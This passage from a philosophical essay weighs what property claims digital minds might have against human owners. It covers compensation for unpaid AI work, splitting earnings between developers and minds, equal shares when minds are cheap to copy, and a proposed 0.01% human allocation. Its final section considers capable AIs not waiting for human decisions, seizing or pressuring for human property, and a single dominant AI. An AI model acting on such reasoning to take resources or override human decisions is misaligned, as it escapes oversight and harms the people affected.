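Persad (2015), in *On H. M. Oliver's "Established Expectations and American Economic Policies"*, finds the same pattern in modern policy. In 1940, Oliver predicted that protecting everyone's expectations would be self-defeating because those expectations conflict. Persad replies that governments avoid the conflict by placing the burden on people who have no settled expectations yet. They cut spending on children to protect pensions and limit new building, which protects homeowners but harms people looking for a home.

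Applied to the three owners, these considerations might lead to something like this:

| Owner | Keeps | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer, 10 hectares | The house and fields | Nothing, as she loses nothing |
| Landlord, 500 hectares | Enough land for one family, if he wants to farm it | Several years' notice and a falling share of the rents |
| Company, 500 hectares | Nothing | Short notice, since the discount covered its risk |

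As with tainted titles, general rules would work better than having courts weigh each owner's case. The law could exempt a home and a family-sized farm, take a rising share of anything above that, and take effect on a date announced well in advance. Some owners would fare worse than they should, including the landlord who had planted every wood. But small owners would know at once that they were safe, which matters more for preventing alarm than getting every case right.

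The tenants can appeal to security too because, like the freed man with no land, they may own too little to make any plans. Goodin suggests, more tentatively than in his main argument, that the state should guarantee everyone enough to make plans. He argues that people who don't know where they will sleep tonight can think of little else and can't plan for the next ten years.

A rich owner can object that taking his property also reduces his ability to plan. Goodin replies that losing some luxurious project is much less serious than being unable to plan at all, and that extra resources probably add less and less to a person's independence, just as they do to her happiness. He concedes that disrupting a project already under way matters more than failing to help someone start one. This again favours people who already own something, but it hardly justifies keeping 500 hectares for one landlord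 while his tenants can't count on next month's food.

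## What claims digital minds would have against human owners

A landlord who can't justify keeping 500 hectares does not therefore owe them to anyone who asks. Suppose a digital mind arrives in the second valley and demands half of the land because the present owners' grandparents stole it from the tenants' grandparents. The theft gives the tenants a claim to the land but gives the digital mind none.

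An argument for giving human owners' property to digital minds therefore has to show both that the owners lack a good title and that the property should go to digital minds rather than to somebody else. The rectificatory, socialist and egalitarian versions of the objection give different reasons for the second claim, and they would support transferring anything from almost none of the property to almost all of it.

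### Minds that people have wronged

Rectifying past injustice mostly favours humans. Nobody could have robbed a mind that did not yet exist, and a mind built in 2050 will not be descended from the evicted tenant farmers. If the state seized all badly titled land and shared it with digital minds, the farmers would again lose part of their farms.

An exception might be an emulation of a wronged person, which is a computer simulation of that person's brain detailed enough to think as they did. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that being emulated could count as surviving, much like waking from a coma. If so, a farmer who lost her land at 20 and had her brain emulated at 70 would keep her claim. But the claim should not grow if she copies herself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights collectively.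 In that case, 1,000 copies of the farmer would share one claim to a £100,000 farm, and each share would be worth £100.

Digital minds that have worked without pay would have a more direct complaint. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give that consent. They say today's training methods would be extremely unethical if used on humans, since they involve no consent, frequent deletion and no provision for release. Even an AI with dangerous goals might deserve compensation for restrictions placed on it for public safety. To make later payment possible, Bostrom and Shulman want developers to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems, at perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running them.

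If such systems have interests that matter morally, their claims avoid most of the problems that weaken claims to land taken three generations ago. The victim, or a stored copy, still exists. The company that used the system may still be trading, and it has records of how much work the system did. The company might object that the mind is no worse off, because it was created only to work and a company that behaved better would never have built it. The same argument would protect a slaveholder against claims by children born on his plantation.

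Digital minds would have these claims against only some human owners. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to produce 65% of the digital minds in existence ten years after the first one. Those companies and their shareholders would owe most of the debt. A farmer who had never used an AI would owe the digital minds nothing, no matter how her family acquired its land.

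### Who made the product

A producer's claim could be much larger. If AI workers did nearly all the work, Thompson's rule that producers should own what they make would give those workers nearly everything. Humans living on dividends would be in the position of his idle landlords.

The humans would answer that they supplied the hardware, the training and the text the AI learned from. Current law favours them completely, because AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, as Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi suggests a compromise in which the company owns a stake of less than 100% in the AI's earnings. Assadi works for a firm that sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in AI development, but his proposal would cost companies like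 his firm's customers money.

Suppose a company spends £20 million training a mind and £20 million running it, and the mind produces goods worth £100 million before it becomes obsolete. After the company recovers its costs, £60 million remains.

| Rule | To the company | To the mind |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns the mind, as now | £60m | Nothing |
| Thompson's capitalist's measure | £60m | Nothing |
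| The company has a 25% stake | £15m | £45m |
| Thompson's labourer's measure | A modest fee | Nearly £60m |

The capitalist's measure leaves a worker only what he could have produced without the owner's machinery. Thompson's mechanic could have made something with his hands, but a digital mind could not exist without hardware, so this measure gives it nothing. It makes sense to ask how much a human weaver contributed and how much the loom did, but a digital mind is both the worker and the machine, so its output can't be divided this way.

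It is not very attractive to give a digital mind's developer either all of what the mind produces or none of it. Parents and schools spend a great deal on educating a child, normally without gaining a right to a share of her wages. But companies would build few minds if each could leave on its first day and keep everything it produced. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, had earlier wondered whether AI property rights were secretly a proposal to pause AI development. Assadi considers treating the training cost as a signing bonus, but concedes that the cost is far too large for that. A partial stake is more plausible, though the principle that producers own their product does not settle how large that stake should be.

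Competition could also make the producer's claim worth very little. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if people keep making digital minds until another one is no longer worth its cost, wages could fall towards the cost of running a mind. In the example, the £60 million would then pass to customers or to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as land and energy. At market prices, each mind could keep all its earnings and have nothing left after paying for its electricity.

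The rule would also leave out anyone who produces nothing. Shiller thinks the most numerous digital minds will probably be virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games, and it is unclear what a game character produces. The rule might leave out most humans too, once AIs did their jobs better. A socialist who wants those humans provided for needs some principle besides contribution, and Thompson himself came to favour equal shares.

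### Equal shares and cheap copies

Whether digital minds would get an equal share depends on their moral status, which means how far their interests matter for their own sake. Shulman and Bostrom adopt two principles that Bostrom had earlier set out with Eliezer Yudkowsky:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.
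- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** the same holds if the two beings differ only in how they came into existence.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* observes that someone could accept both of these and still believe that no computer is conscious. Equal status also doesn't require identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of choosing a younger patient over an older one for a life-saving treatment because the younger patient will benefit more.

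Still, Shulman and Bostrom take the principles seriously enough to ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A common defence of such privileges is that people may favour members of their own community. But this defence would also apply to an AI that had worked for years as somebody's assistant, and might justify favouring it over a human stranger in a distant country.

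Equal shares are a problem because software is so easy to copy. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his range covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends £1 trillion a year on a basic income, or £20,000 each. If 950 million digital minds acquire an equal claim, everyone's payment falls to £1,000. If a human needs £10,000 a year to live and a digital mind needs £100, the humans starve while each digital mind has ten times what it needs.

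*Questions about and Objections* replies that equality need not mean equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people consider this unfair. On the figures above, meeting everyone's basic needs would cost £595 billion, well within the budget. This is a good answer until the digital minds multiply again. If they reached 5 billion, which would take fewer than three doublings, meeting everyone's basic needs would cost the entire £1 trillion budget.

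So a guaranteed income that includes digital minds requires some limit on making them. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by arguing that if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict human reproduction too. A state might require a bond large enough to support each new mind, or issue a fixed number of permits. At 5% interest, a mind that costs £100 a year to run would need a bond of £2,000. Under the bond scheme, every digital mind would begin life with a small fund, which children born to the valley's tenants do not have.

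Copying would also distort elections, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their votes with the copies. If a woman made nine copies, she and each copy would have a tenth of a vote. This removes the temptation to copy oneself before an election, but it leaves the copies with less voting power because of a decision they did not make. The rule also doesn't help with a mind that a company designs from scratch, because the company has no vote to share.

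### Three ways to divide everything

Equality gives a digital mind at most the same claim as a human, but a super-beneficiary might have a much stronger one. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, or enjoy pleasures more intense than any human can feel.

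Most people would reply that they have no duty to give their property to whoever would enjoy it most, and that nobody may take it from them for this purpose. Many non-utilitarian theories agree. But an owner can give this reply only if the property is rightfully his, and the second valley's landlord has trouble showing that. The objection to existing property therefore helps a super-beneficiary by weakening the owner's answer to an argument from well-being, though it does not give the super-beneficiary a title.

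Shulman and Bostrom think a conflict of this kind has a good compromise. They compare three allocations:

| | To humans | To super-beneficiaries | How a total utilitarian would rate it | How an ordinary human would rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far below B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% as good as A, or better |

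Allocation C gives up almost nothing by utilitarian standards, and it leaves humans very rich if digital minds make the total astronomically large. Shulman and Bostrom recommend making C more likely at the expense of both extremes, because either side may be morally mistaken, people hold different values, and a compromise reduces conflict.

*Questions about and Objections* objects that they never explain the 90% figure. They presumably assume that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty, but the figure depends heavily on how much less. Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth and is zero at the level of wealth where life is barely worth living. If allocation A would give each person 10⁴⁰ times that level, C would give 10³⁶ times and be 90% as good, since 36 is 90% of 40. If A would give only 10¹⁰ times, C would give 10⁶ times and be 60% as good. So the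 figure requires either extraordinary abundance or human well-being that levels off faster than a logarithm.

Humans own nearly everything now, so a 0.01% share would make them poorer on average until total wealth had grown 10,000-fold. A sensible version of the compromise would leave people roughly their present wealth at first and give digital minds most of the growth. Bentham would have found this easier to accept than a transfer of existing wealth, because far fewer people have planned around wealth that does not exist yet.

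Caviola and Saad's survey, conducted in February and March 2025, asked experts what share of digital minds' total welfare, ten years after the first one, would belong to super-beneficiaries, minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but the mean was 23.1% because some respondents gave much higher estimates. Doubters saw little commercial reason to build such minds and suspected that welfare would not keep pace with computing power. Others replied that faster hardware could fit far more experience into each hour, and that even a few super-beneficiaries might account for most of the total.

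That is less reassuring than it sounds for anyone worried about human claims, because a small, cheap mind can be very efficient without having 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent also expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. So huge numbers of ordinary digital minds may be the more urgent problem.

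A utilitarian accepts allocation C only because it reduces total well-being so little. On *group prioritarianism*, a non-utilitarian theory, sharing is better in itself. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Group prioritarianism applies this to whole groups, so the more well-being a group already has, the less a further gain to it adds to the overall good. Ordinary prioritarianism does not protect humanity, because it still counts replacing one happy human with ten happier machines as an improvement.

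Suppose super-beneficiaries produce 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources as humans do, and the value of a group's well-being rises with its square root. If humans receive *x*% of resources, the best division is the one that maximises

√*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*))

The answer is *x* ≈ 0.1, so humans should receive about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans should receive 0.01%, as in allocation C. But if we replace the square root with a logarithm, the best division gives each group half. The theory therefore supports sharing but doesn't determine how much each group should get, and choosing the square root because its answer is convenient would not justify that answer.

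The theory's implications also depend on how minds are divided into groups. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form one group, it may be no different from utilitarianism. The theory's supporters need to treat humans and super-beneficiaries as separate groups because the two differ so much in well-being. They would then find it hard to deny that landlords and tenants are also separate groups, and that the tenants should have priority.

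### Which humans would keep the 0.01%

Allocation C gives 0.01% of resources to "humans" without specifying which ones. Shulman and Bostrom defend an arrangement of "preserved human property rights and social privilege", and in practice preserving property rights would let present owners keep most of the human share.

The table divides the 0.01% among 8 billion people, first equally and then according to today's distribution of wealth. One unit is a quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of all resources.

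| Average share per person | Equal division | In proportion to present wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Next 40% | 12.5 | 7 |
| Richest tenth | 12.5 | 94 |
| Richest 60,000 people | 12.5 | About 100,000 |

Bostrom and Shulman later suggested some minimum shares. They find it most plausible that everybody should have at least a fantastically good life. They see a weaker case for giving each person at least one quadrillionth of all resources, and a still weaker one for leaving present humanity in control of perhaps 10%, "with a broad distribution". If the 0.01% were divided in proportion to present wealth, people in the poorest half would get only half a quadrillionth each on average. The later proposals therefore protect humans regardless of their present wealth, although Bostrom and Shulman think these proposals are also compatible with large private returns for AI developers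 and investors.

The arguments for the compromise also mostly favour humans as such. The worry that it might be wrong to give everything to super-beneficiaries is a reason to set something aside for humanity, but not to give one human 200,000 times as much as another. The argument from bargaining power is an exception, because the largest owners would have the most to offer in a negotiation and could do the most damage by walking out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that ownership of capital and land is already much more unequal than income. Shulman and Bostrom concede, in a related discussion, that dividing things by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right".

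They support the compromise by comparing humans to minorities whom people think it acceptable to protect at some expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Elderly and disabled people have a claim to support because they need it, as would humans who could no longer earn a living, whereas the Royal Family's position depends on inheritance. The comparison with disabled people would justify a good life for every human, but a billionaire would need the comparison with the Royal Family to justify keeping his fortune.

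### Minds built to expect little

Any compromise has to survive after digital minds outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They recognise that this looks suspicious, since many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them respect existing property. They answer that a programmer has to give a mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. A well-designed mind might also avoid the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer.

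Even if designing preferences is acceptable, it makes expectations a poor guide to what a mind should receive. Suppose a company builds two minds, Ada and Ben, that do the same work equally well. It designs Ada to expect half of what she earns and Ben to expect nothing. A new law then gives all their earnings to the company. Ada is disappointed and Ben is not, so a legislator who follows the security principle has more reason to spare Ada. But the only difference between them is the company's design choice. The company could even delete Ada's expectation just before the law took effect.

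The same trick works in the other direction. A company could build a billion minds that each confidently expected to receive a hectare of farmland. Together, their claims would cover more than half of the world's cropland. The minds' disappointment might be real, but the landowners would have done nothing to cause it. Under Alexander Brown's test for legitimate expectations, applied to companies, the company would rightly be responsible for the expectations because it created them.

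Bentham already faced a version of this problem with the pauper's child who has learned to want little. Upbringing shapes people imperfectly, so some poor children still grow up angry, but a company that could design minds exactly could prevent that anger entirely.

Low expectations are different from modest needs. Ben expects no pay, but he may still benefit from having his own computing time, so he loses something when the company keeps it. Another mind might need almost nothing to be satisfied, like the one Shulman and Bostrom imagine whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. Giving it land would be pointless, and if anything is wrong with its situation, the wrong was in creating it that way.

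Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not enough where a company has engineered it, or where one unusually compliant worker can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They oppose building minds that would probably suffer, even ones designed to be glad they exist. They also prefer minds whose wishes do not conflict strongly with everyone else's, which would discourage anyone from building the billion land-seekers. None of these proposed safeguards bases what a mind is owed on what it expects. A legislator could instead consider its needs, its contributions and what others have promised it.

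### AIs that fear being next

Very capable AIs might not wait for humans to decide what they deserve. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that if these AIs owned property themselves, they would still have a selfish reason to leave human property alone, because an AI that helped expropriate humans might be expropriated next.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution and enough force to win a war. His main answer is that a total seizure would destroy everyone's trust in property. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government took over industry and requisitioned grain. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The country was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures caused only part of these declines.

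This is Bentham's argument about alarm, applied to AIs that would fear for their own property if they saw humans lose theirs. It differs from Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights, which depends mainly on gains from trade. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, so that humans and AIs would both gain more from trading repeatedly than from fighting. Their argument works best while humans have something useful to sell. Assadi thinks his own would hold even if humans did no work and lived entirely on their investments.

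In the AXRP interview, Filan objects that productive AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, and continue to respect one another's. Assadi replies that almost every AI will become obsolete as better ones arrive, and will then want to keep its savings. Even if the most advanced AIs felt safe, weaker ones might respond to the seizure by refusing to work for them.

The reply assumes that there are many AIs and that they can't coordinate perfectly. Assadi admits that it would fail against a single dominant AI, because such an AI would have nobody to fear. He puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that might produce one at 5–10%. The reply might also fail if AIs could coordinate far better than humans, or if they agreed to protect property only for AIs. He takes some comfort from the survival of a beach ice-cream seller alongside Amazon, which is vastly better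 organised. But the seller and Amazon are subject to the same courts, whereas the Aboriginal Tasmanians, who lost everything, shared no courts with the British settlers.

Even where it works, the argument gives owners much less than Bentham's rule would, because it protects only a general rule that nobody will suddenly lose everything. Assadi remarks that property law has varied greatly between societies, and that property is extremely secure in the Nordic countries, which have long had social democratic governments. AIs could therefore vote for a steep, predictable tax on large fortunes without giving small owners much to fear.

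A narrower seizure might not frighten the AIs either, if it had as clear a limit as the abolition of slavery did. AIs that had earned their property could agree to confiscate only inherited wealth. A landlord's heir would then lose his 500 hectares, but an old AI would keep the savings from its working life. The agreement would be harder to keep if AIs passed their wealth to copies of themselves, because the copies would be heirs too.

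Assadi also accepts that taking part of a people's property can be economically rational without being just. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and then give up most of their territory in partly forced sales. Assadi thinks this made economic sense but Andrew Jackson's later policy of breaking treaties did not, because other tribes learned from it never to trust the United States. AIs that reasoned like Jefferson might press humans to sell most of what they own but leave them enough to live well. The fear of being the next to lose property would not rule this out, provided the AIs kept to the terms afterwards.

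Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually in any case, because they will earn more than humans and invest their earnings. The rule that protected human investors would then mainly protect the fortunes of early AIs. If wages later disappeared and shares of wealth became fixed, a mind created after that would find nearly everything already owned, some of it by AIs that had stopped working long before. It would have the same complaint against them that the tenants' children have against the landlord.
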